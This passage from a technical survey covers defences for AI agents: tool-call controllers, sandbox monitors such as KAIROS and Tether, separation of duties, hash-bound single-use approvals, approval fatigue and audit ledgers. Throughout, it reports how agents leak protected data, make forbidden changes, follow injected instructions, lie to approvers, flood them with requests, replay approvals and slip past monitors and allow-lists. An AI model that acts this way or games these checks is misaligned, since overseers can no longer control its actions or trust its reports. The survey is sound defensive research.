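The tests used imitations of two business systems: Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to an IT department. Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks and ran each one three times in each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The main comparison uses only the trials in which agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt and worked either with or without the controller.

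An exchange counted as a "trace failure" if its record showed that protected data reached the agent, that an exact protected value appeared in the agent's final answer, or that a forbidden change took effect. A language model separately judged whether the agent had done what the user asked. On the third measure, an allowed task counted as "safe and useful" if the agent finished it with no trace failure and the judge found no disclosure.

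| Share of trials, all four models | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

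The prompt rules made the agents disclose less in their answers, but they hardly affected what the agents read or changed. This makes prompt instructions a weak safeguard, because data that has reached the agent can leave in its next tool call. Checking the agent's answers didn't help either. In a test with Sonnet, a second model reviewed every message before the user received it, and the trace-failure rate was still 58.6%.

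The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% is 57.4 points, but the paper's main estimate is a reduction of 41.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The two figures differ because many tasks are variants of each other. The 71 tasks form 35 groups of variants; 23 groups have a single task and the largest has 12. The percentages in the table count every trial equally, so larger groups have more influence. The main estimate averages within each group, then weights all groups equally. If a group of 12 tasks improved by 80 points and a single task by 20, the first method would give about 75 points and the second 50. The main estimate is the better guide to how the controller might do on a new kind of task.

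Much of the drop in fulfilled tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, comes from the choice of tasks. The policy denied the requested operation in ten tasks and held it in two, and the judge counted all twelve as unfulfilled with the controller in place. The policy let only five tasks through unchanged, and agents fulfilled 90.0% of those. In the 54 tasks where the controller altered the request or the reply, agents fulfilled 71.7%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the controller would interfere with ordinary work, where most calls should need no change.

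The same change in behaviour explains how fewer tasks could succeed while more were both safe and useful. Without the controller, an agent could make a forbidden update and get credit for completing the task, but not for a safe result. With each group weighted equally, the safe and useful share rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2) according to the main judge and by 19.1 points according to a second. Both judges were language models, and nobody checked their verdicts by hand.

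The near-zero failure rate is roughly as expected, since the agent never sees a field that the controller removes. A breakdown of the results on Sonnet is more useful for deciding how to build a controller. Controls on whole records, which could deny a call, narrow a query or drop rows, prevented trace failures in only 46.7% of trials. Also removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and adding masking of whole fields and blocking of certain writes raised it to 88.6%. Masking patterns within text brought it to 100%. A controller that can only allow or deny calls would have missed more than half of the failures in this test, because the sensitive data was inside records that the agent had good reason to read.

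A persistent attacker made little difference. In 20 of the tasks, another model acted as the attacker for up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. It caused a trace failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the controller and in 0.9% with it. However, the attacker had no access to the policy and didn't probe the connectors for errors, where a skilled person would probably start.

Even with the full controller, four answers in 1,065 trials contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. It had worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. Database researchers have known about this second problem since the 1970s. Rounding the counts or limiting repeated queries might reduce it, but the paper tests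 neither. The controller's filtering can also mislead an honest agent. If the operations agent receives 100 errors and mistakes them for the whole log, it may blame the wrong component.

### Tool calls and operating-system events

A controller of this kind works well when each tool has a clear purpose, such as restarting the payment service. But a call like "run this script" gives it little information, and the operations agent has a sandbox so that it can run scripts. By contrast, a monitor at the boundary of the sandbox or virtual machine, such as KAIROS, covers whatever a script does to the outside world, but only as file operations and network requests.

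| What the agent does | At the tool call | At the operating-system boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the payment service | "Restart this service in this namespace" | A web request to the API server |
| Searches a large log with a script | "Run this script" | Reads of the log file; a write to a results file |
| Runs a script that also copies a password to an outside address | "Run this script" | A read of the configuration file; a connection to an unknown address |
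| Proposes a configuration change | "Commit this change to this repository" | File writes; a web request to the Git server |

Christodorescu and colleagues treat the choice of level as an open research problem. A policy about clicks and keystrokes breaks whenever a screen changes, while a policy about goals may give the controller nothing concrete to check. A level in between sometimes works, and they cite ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, as an example. It applies its rules to web requests, because any sequence of clicks that changes something on a site has to end in a request with a recognisable meaning. Kubernetes allows a similar approach, since its API server can use admission policies to check the content of each requested change.

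KAIROS and a newer system called Tether both work at the operating-system level and are designed to recover some of the meaning that gets lost there.

### How KAIROS holds an action back

Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees for KAIROS:

- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

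These apply even if an attacker completely controls the agent, as long as the isolation holds, but they don't ensure that the monitor releases only harmless effects.

The monitor checks whether a rule forbids the action, whether the values that steer it, such as the destination of a message, come from a trusted source, and whether the data it carries may go to that destination. An address from the engineer's own request would count as trusted, for example, while an address from a customer's order form would not. The monitor rejects a forbidden action immediately, releases an action that passes all three checks, and defers everything else.

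The second guarantee makes deferral useful because the monitor can wait for more evidence. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a coding agent follows a setup guide and tries to install a hook, a script that Git runs at every commit. Many projects use hooks, so blocking them all would disrupt normal work. KAIROS writes the hook to a copy of the files that only the agent can see and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider. The policy blocks the request, and the decision-maker, a language model or a person, now has good reason to discard the hook as well.

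Network requests are harder to hold. The monitor can keep a request waiting and return a stand-in reply if the agent only needs to know that the request succeeded, but someone has to approve or reject it immediately if the agent needs the content of the real reply. A stand-in reply could also mislead the operations agent. If the monitor held a restart but reported success, the agent would check the payment service, find the old pods still failing and perhaps conclude that restarting doesn't help.

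The benchmark results show a cost of this sort on longer tasks:

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, undefended → KAIROS | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks), GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo (adaptive attacks), GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

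On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%. On AutoDojo, an attacking model rewrote its text over six rounds and got through more often. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the decision-maker mistook the document's instructions for the user's. An operations agent following a runbook is in the same position. The figures for undefended agents on both benchmarks come from the benchmarks' publishers, not from a fresh run.

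A bigger limitation is that these benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine for KAIROS to watch. Hempel and colleagues passed the simulated tool calls to the monitor through an adapter, and for each tool the policy declared whether its action was reversible and which argument held the destination. A real deployment of KAIROS wouldn't have that information. The results are good evidence for holding doubtful actions and deciding later, but little evidence of how well this works on raw files and web requests. The comparison with other defences has the same limitation. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a model derives from the task, let through 11.5% of the AgentDojo attacks, but both systems worked on tool calls in that test, so the level of enforcement can't explain the difference between their results.

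The speed measurements did use the real boundary. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

### How Tether works out what a command did

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) works out what an agent's shell command does by running it in a temporary layer over the file system. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It uses the system calls to infer a short list of general actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file to that site", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the layer.

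The policy can account for earlier commands because Tether labels files. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to read a sensitive inventory and upload a harmless report. It uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. A check on the command alone can't distinguish the two uploads. Tether gives the report the inventory's "sensitive" label during the copy, so it refuses the second upload. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

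System calls don't show which bytes went where inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a search across the whole disk opens every secret file, and afterwards Tether treats the agent as if it had read them all.

The test replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Fifty of those 74 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which a cautious operator might want to stop anyway. On the same sessions, with default settings, the language-model monitor in the coding tool Claude Code caught 91.6% of the harmful ones and stopped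 9.7% of the harmless ones. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's policy as text, it stopped fewer harmless sessions (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer harmful ones (89.2%). The monitor missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour wasn't apparent from the command line.

The figure of 344 out of 344 covers only sessions within Tether's scope, where every command ran in the foreground and used operations that Tether can model. Among the other sessions that could still run in the test environment, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena needed a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a change to a permitted file was malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used background processes or databases. Tether can't distinguish good uses of these from bad ones. It can block them all, but an operations agent would then have a hard time fixing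 a payment service.

The policy also benefited from repeated tuning. A language model drafted its rules, and Sistla and colleagues refined them on sessions from the benchmarks. They used each task's legitimate description to set its labels, not the hidden harmful goal, but a new environment would need its own tuning.

They wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, and proved seven properties for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs concern the inferred actions, so they apply to the real system only if those actions are inferred correctly from system calls. They also tested the system with an attacking model, which exposed gaps in that inference, such as an unhandled type of file link, and succeeded in 40% of its tasks against an early version. After three rounds of fixes it succeeded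 in none, though there were only ten tasks.

### From events to intentions

To judge a system call, an engineer must first know which operation it performs, such as whether a web request restarts a service, deletes it or only asks for its status. The engineer must then decide whether that operation is warranted, such as whether the fault calls for a restart at all. Security researchers call the gap between the event and the operation the semantic gap, and it is why Hempel and colleagues consider checks at the two levels complementary. A tool controller largely closes this gap because a well-defined tool names the operation. Tether closes part of it for files and shell commands. However, the current version can't read encrypted web traffic to real sites, so it could detect that the agent had contacted the API server but not what the agent had requested.

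None of the three systems reliably takes the second step. OBPE can hold a restart during business hours if somebody has written that rule, and the decision-maker in KAIROS can compare an action with the engineer's request and guess. If a customer's log entry prompted a restart that fits both the rules and the request, all three systems would probably allow it.

For the operations agent, the two levels complement each other. The tool controller can check restarts and commits, whose meaning is clear. If scripts in the sandbox don't need the network, a monitor around the sandbox can block every connection, including those to the API server and the Git server, without interpreting what a script is trying to do. The agent then has to use a named tool for anything outside the sandbox, and the controller can apply the owner's rules to that call.

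## Separating proposal, approval and execution

Fixed rules can stop the operations agent from restarting the wrong service, but they can't determine whether tonight's fault requires a restart. If the tool controller holds the restart request for that reason, someone outside the agent has to decide whether to approve it. The agent must not be able to change the request after the controller holds it.

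Organisations have an old rule for such decisions, separation of duties, under which nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In an accounts office, one clerk prepares a payment and another signs it, so a theft needs two dishonest people and a costly mistake needs two careless ones. Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, applied the rule to agents in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* and measured the result. Jing's system has four roles:

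- The planner is the agent. It drafts actions but has no right to carry them out.
- The policy gate compares each action with written rules and, like the tool controller, permits it, denies it or holds it for a person.
- The privileged executor has the rights to act. It runs only what the gate or a person has approved, and checks the approval itself before it starts.
- The auditor reads the record of all this on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It has no part in deciding what runs.

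In the payment example, the tool controller and its policy engine are the gate, and the Kubernetes adapter is the executor. Jing's whole implementation has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, so it is small enough to read and test in full, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

### Agents that approve each other

Splitting the roles achieves little if the approver is another agent. Jing quotes an industry analysis in which Kovrr observes that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose a company adds a second agent to review the first agent's restarts. If both agents read the payment log, the same customer-written text in it can mislead both. If the reviewer reads only the first agent's explanation, an attacker who controls the first agent can write that explanation.

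*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval names exactly the action that runs. The paper cites a two-week exercise, *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents rightly distrusted an email purportedly from their owner. They then tried to confirm the owner's identity by asking the owner's account, which might itself have been compromised.

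A system's design can rule out self-approval. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. *L3M* also offers an optional pattern in which one party writes a program, a gate approves its exact bytes, and a different party runs it.

Jing didn't test agents that collude, but the main results count every held action as approved, which is the worst a compromised approver could do. The measured protection therefore comes from outright denials and the sandbox, and wouldn't disappear if the approver approved everything.

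A model can still be a useful approver if it gets its facts from a trusted source. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models the user's task and a set of proposed actions, some of them harmful. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's descriptions, and 98% when trusted software showed them a card built from the call itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless actions, but this rate drops to 2% if we exclude refusals caused by placeholder text in the test messages that looked wrong. The test used a fixed set of 23 harmful actions, so it doesn't show how the models would cope with an attacker who kept adjusting the request.

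### Requests that a gate can read

Jing's gate accepts actions as typed requests or as shell text. A typed request names one operation from a fixed list, such as "restart", and gives each argument in a set form, such as "payments namespace" and "payment service". The gate only has to compare these values with its rules.

A shell command is harder to judge because it is a small program. A shell accepts many spellings of the same file name, and one command can start another program that performs the action. A gate that reads the command text has to predict what the shell will do with it, and any wrong prediction leaves a gap in the policy. In Jing's tests, a gate that checked only command text let through 43.6% of the attacks designed to disguise a forbidden action.

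Only 18 of the 117 attacks came in typed form, and a version that accepted only typed requests let through four of those 18 (22.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 45.2%). That sample is too small to establish how much typed requests help. The main argument for them is that they simplify the gate's task.

People also have trouble judging shell commands from their text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but accepting it means accepting whatever code the script contains.

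Typed requests don't solve that problem for scripts. If the operations agent writes a repair script that has to run outside its sandbox, the approval must cover the script's contents.

### One approval for one action

Jing's first version checked that the request was the one the gate had approved, but not that the file was still the same, so the agent could replace an approved script before the executor ran it. The fix uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from data. Changing one byte of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The gate now records the script's hash when it decides, and both the gate and the executor compute the hash again before the script runs.

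Kodathala and colleagues point to a similar rule in European legal standards for remote payments. The code that a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, and it stops working if either changes.

A restart doesn't involve a script, so the hash covers the request. Combining Jing's checks with those of similar designs, a held restart could go like this:

1. The agent proposes to restart the payment service. The controller writes the request in a standard form, so that equal requests always give equal bytes, then stores it and computes its hash.
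2. The policy requires a person's decision. The controller builds a card from the stored request and sends it to the engineer.
3. The engineer approves the card on a phone that the agent can't reach. The approval contains the hash, an identifier and an expiry time.
4. The Kubernetes adapter computes the hash of the request it is about to carry out and compares it with the approval. It also checks that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used it.
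5. The adapter marks the approval as used.
6. The adapter restarts the service and records the result.

Podala Narasimha describes almost the same case, in which an engineer approves a restart in a production payments namespace and the approval is tied to a hash of the tool and its arguments. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, an approval is required in addition to the other checks. Under that rule, the engineer's approval wouldn't lift the limit of one restart in ten minutes.

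The adapter marks the approval as used before it acts because it might crash between the two steps. If it acted first, the approval would still look unused after the crash, and the adapter could perform the approved restart twice. When it marks the approval first, a crash can only lose the approval, and the engineer has to tap the phone again. *Agenra* and *AGATE* both use this order, and *Agenra* treats the approval as used even if the tool fails.

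Making each approval token single-use does not guarantee that the approved action runs only once. Suppose the adapter restarts the service but its reply gets lost, and the agent tries again. If the controller issues a new token based on the engineer's earlier decision, the service restarts twice even though each token was used only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore ties the use count to the action and the person's original confirmation, and keeps it in a record that survives crashes, so a new token for the same confirmation does not allow another use.

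A hash also doesn't cover the state of the cluster. If someone changes the payment service's configuration after the engineer approves, the same restart may start different software. A short expiry time reduces this risk. The gate in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and checks the meaning of a request against a trusted snapshot of the system that will receive it. For the restart, the controller could include the configuration's version in the request, so that any change to the configuration would invalidate the approval.

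Jing's benchmark has 31 cases in which something changes after approval or the agent misuses an approval. Checking the file just before execution raised the share of cases the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In a separate test with real files, two of seven changes made after approval deleted a decoy file before this check was added, and none of the seven ran afterward. Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked replays from 77.8% to 100%. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, substitution and replay attacks always succeeded against an approval that didn't name the action, and never against their full design.

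Products on the market are less strict. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could test how eight of them tied an approval to the approved action. In four of the eight, the action could still change after a person had approved it.

### What Jing's benchmark found

Jing ran eight versions of the system on 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on the approval process, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. The main measure, effective attack success, covers the disguised actions except for five that could never have run on the test machine. Including those five would overstate how many attacks the gate stopped.

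| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Normal tasks wrongly denied (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a file check just before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the entire drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else, including many that the gate had misclassified, because it blocks a forbidden write however the agent phrases the command. Jing says it would be a mistake to credit the four roles with the 7.7% figure.

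The sandbox also caused all the wrong denials. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent write to, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. Making the gate and the sandbox permit the same folders would probably prevent many of these denials. The first count gave a wrong-denial rate of 20.4%, but Jing's review found that five of the eleven tasks only read files and that the real sandbox would have allowed them.

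That error was possible because the 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour, not from running every case in the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against a real installation. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five had an effect, or 7.6%. The similar percentages don't confirm the model, because none of the five attacks that it predicted would succeed were among the five that did. A comparison of 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off is better evidence. Turning it off let 45 more attacks run, and no attack ran only when it was on. The real tests also showed that the sandbox didn't restrict deletions on a second disk, which allowed an escape that the model had missed.

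Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace the gate. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and judged 150 of the cases five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure may overstate how often the models ignored the prompt. In the main results, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request, so a model that stopped to ask as instructed could count as a failure. The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse, as all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

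The study is a preprint by one author, who wrote the system, the policy and the attacks. It ran on a single Windows machine, so the percentages are weak evidence about Kubernetes. Jing found four defects, all through testing rather than design review, and these are more likely to carry over. In one, a programming error made the gate refuse every typed request of two kinds, which at first looked like strictness.

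### People who approve by habit

Asking an engineer for approval only helps if the engineer reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from the company's test with dangerous commands, in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the blog Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. These details are second-hand, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic reviewer, so independent researchers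 should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

Independent experiments also find that people approve many actions they shouldn't, even in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the request. Some of those actions were harmless, such as a call to confirm a flight, but about a third of this group let the assistant read private messages.

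Asking less often didn't help in Yan's experiment. A second group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the owner of the payments policy should use it sparingly.

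Better information helps more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In many of the unsafe requests, the last step looked innocent and only the earlier steps revealed the problem. For the operations agent, this could be a request to attach a diagnosis file to a support ticket, when the file contains a password from a configuration file it read an hour ago. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

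| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests, so an approval that names the exact action can still be a bad one. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have had no effect. The study was small and exploratory, and a person who expects half of all requests to be unsafe is likely to read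 more carefully than an engineer who sees one unsafe request a year.

It also matters who wrote the information the approver sees. Podala Narasimha proposes showing the engineer the reason for a request next to its exact arguments. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent lied about its action and the approver believed whatever the agent wrote. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with a trusted card, because the card also displayed the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The approvers were computer models with assumed habits, so the result points to a design risk and is not an estimate of how people behave. An engineer may want to read the agent's diagnosis, but it should be labelled as the agent's text and kept apart from the facts.

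An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by flooding the approver with requests. Kodathala and colleagues limit how many requests can wait at once and lock out an agent after three denials. In their simulations, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with these limits, down from 100% without them. None of the seven agent systems they could test for flooding had any such limit within a single run.

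Some products offer to remember an approval. This means fewer prompts, but it can turn one careless click into a lasting permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and so shouldn't be taken as a wish to automate the decision.

The most dependable response is to let fixed rules settle more decisions, so that people have fewer to make. Hossain and colleagues also ran their monitor as an automatic gate, without human approval. With one agent, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. The payment service's owner could set rules that deny any request that exposes the password, allow one restart every ten minutes during quiet hours, and ask the engineer only about restarts at busy times. None of these experiments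 tested on-call engineers who receive one such card a night, so how carefully they would read it is unknown.

### A record that the agent can't write

When an engineer approves something harmful, the company needs to find out what happened. It can't rely on the agent's own account, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls what it reports. The components around the agent should instead log what they observe. In an April 2026 panel discussion published by the OpenInfra community site Superuser, Kubernetes maintainer Janet Kuo of Google said that logging for agents should be "completely out of band".

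Jing's system records each decision, execution, result and closing step in a ledger, an append-only file outside the agent's reach. An auditor can look for gaps in it, such as an approved action with no result. The ledger was complete when the system handled one request at a time.

The ledger lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Nothing reported an error, and the software that read the ledger skipped damaged lines. Jing fixed the loss by making each process lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the record was on disk. After that, no records disappeared in five rounds of tests with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long.

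If the record that marks the engineer's single-use approval as used is lost, the adapter will accept the approval again. A company that runs several copies of its tool controller will have several writers from the start, so it should keep these records in a database that handles simultaneous writes correctly.

The ledger also has to show who approved what. If the controller and the phone share one secret key, anyone who holds the controller's copy can forge the engineer's approval. Kodathala and colleagues have the phone sign the hash with a private key that never leaves the phone, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature later. They found no such record in any of the ten agent systems they examined. The signature proves that the engineer's phone signed that hash, but not that its screen showed the right request, because the part of the phone that signs doesn't display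 what it is signing.

The auditor needs a second source to detect actions that were never recorded in the ledger. Kubernetes can provide one because its API server can log the requests it receives. If that log contains a restart of the payment service and the ledger has no matching approval, either the request bypassed the controller or a record has gone missing.

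## Adapters between tool calls and real systems

The tool controller's rules are about operations such as "restart the payment service", but the API server accepts web requests about pods and other Kubernetes objects. An adapter translates between the two. When the operations agent asks for a restart, the Kubernetes adapter works in five steps:

1. It parses the call into a tool name and a set of named arguments.
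2. It validates the arguments. The namespace and the service must each be a single name in the expected form. An empty service name has to be an error, because Kubernetes reads an empty selector (the condition that picks out pods) as matching every pod in the namespace.
3. It maps the call to an operation and a resource, here "restart" and "the payment service in the payments namespace". The controller bases its decision on this description.
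4. If the controller permits the call, the adapter finds the service's pods and asks the API server to delete them, and Kubernetes starts replacements.
5. It returns a result, such as which pods it deleted and whether the new ones are ready.

Security depends on the adapter in two ways. If the adapter describes a harmful call incorrectly, a correct policy can let it through. The adapter also acts with its own authority, usually a secret or an account that the agent doesn't have, so an attacker who controls the adapter can send the API server any request the adapter's account allows without consulting the controller.

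### When the mapping omits a field

Suppose the company runs the payment service in two clusters, one in Europe and one in America, and the operations agent looks after the European one. The policy owner permits the agent to restart the payment service in the payments namespace. When the owner wrote that rule, the adapter could connect only to the European cluster. Later, a programmer adds the American cluster and gives the restart tool an optional "cluster" argument, but forgets to add the argument to the mapping. Cluster selection is a realistic feature, since *mcp-kubernetes* (2025), an open-source adapter, can list its configured clusters and switch between them.

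One night the agent misreads a log and names the wrong cluster:

| | The agent's call | The description that the policy judges | What the adapter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restart | Restart | Deletes the service's pods |
| Namespace | Payments | Payments | Payments |
| Service | Payment service | Payment service | Payment service |
| Cluster | America | Missing | America |

The policy permits the call, but the adapter restarts a healthy service on another continent. Testing the policy alone wouldn't find the mistake, because the call as described to the policy is exactly what the owner meant to allow. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for a similar agent checks only the tool's name, the namespace, the number of copies and the repository. Those checks are enough while each adapter reaches a single cluster, but the policy would fail in the same way if an adapter could choose between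 clusters.

Adding the cluster to the mapping fixes this case. To prevent the next one, the adapter should refuse any argument that the mapping doesn't cover. Millstone and colleagues apply the same rule to whole operations, requiring the system to deny any operation the mapping omits or govern it by some other means. Somebody will notice a refused call and extend the mapping. If the adapter lets unmapped operations through, nobody may notice until something breaks, and every new backend feature quietly expands what the agent can do.

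An argument that the agent leaves out can matter as much as one it includes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two releases of GitHub's adapter. When a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A call that explicitly asked for a private repository had the same effect under both releases. A policy that checks only the supplied arguments would detect no problem with the name-only request under either release. The adapter should therefore fill in the default values before it describes the call, so that under version 1.3 the policy is applied to "create a public repository".

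Tool descriptions are often inaccurate even when no attacker is involved. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and judged 9.93% inconsistent. Most of these descriptions included something the code didn't do, which is more likely to make a task fail than to breach security. Others left out effects the code did have, such as storing or transmitting the user's query. A language model made the judgments, so the percentage is approximate. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports 3,449 cases across 10,831 servers in which the stated meaning of a parameter didn't match the schema or code. These descriptions are written for models, but a programmer who built a policy mapping from them would copy the errors.

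Millstone and colleagues test their mappings with handwritten cases and use a separate program to find policy settings that refer to fields the mapping lacks. That program wouldn't have found the missing cluster, because the policy didn't mention it either. A third check that compares the mapping with every argument the tool accepts would have found it.

### Narrow tools and general tools

A restart tool with two arguments is easy to map. Red Hat (2025) describes a much broader Kubernetes adapter, which can create, read, change and delete any kind of Kubernetes resource and run commands inside pods. It defaults to full control of the cluster, with optional read-only and non-destructive modes.

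An agent with a general "update" tool can restart the payment service by changing a timestamp in its configuration, but it can also replace the software the service runs or give its pods another secret. To distinguish these actions, the mapping has to compare the whole configuration before and after the change and determine what each changed field does. Commands run inside a pod are harder to classify because the mapping has to interpret shell text. General web requests are between the two in difficulty, since a policy can restrict their addresses and methods, but someone still has to work out what each permitted request does to the receiving system.

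General tools are popular because they work on problems that nobody planned for, while someone has to write and map a narrow tool before the agent can use it, and then maintain it. As a compromise, Podala Narasimha suggests pairing every tool that changes something directly with another that only proposes the change. The operations agent could then have a narrow restart tool and handle anything unusual by opening a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer reviews before it takes effect.

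Optional restrictions on a general adapter are less dependable because many users never turn them on. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), about 17% of users enable read-only mode in GitHub's adapter. Read-only access can also be unsafe, because the adapter may still be able to read secrets.

### One process for each adapter

Podala Narasimha runs each adapter separately with its own account. His Git adapter can only open pull requests, and his log adapter removes sensitive values before it returns anything. A single program with one account for the Kubernetes, Git and log tools would be simpler to run, but a flaw in any tool would then expose the rights of all of them. For example, the code that reads logs handles text from customers, and an error there could let an attacker change the repository.

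Running each adapter in its own process doesn't keep one call's data apart from the next call's, because most adapters start once and the same process handles every call. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a document-reading tool with hidden code that kept data from earlier calls and sent it to a service the tool was allowed to contact. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and hosts a tool can reach. The defence blocked a direct connection to an unlisted host in every trial but never stopped the leak through the allowed service. In a wider test, a list of allowed destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to an allowed one.

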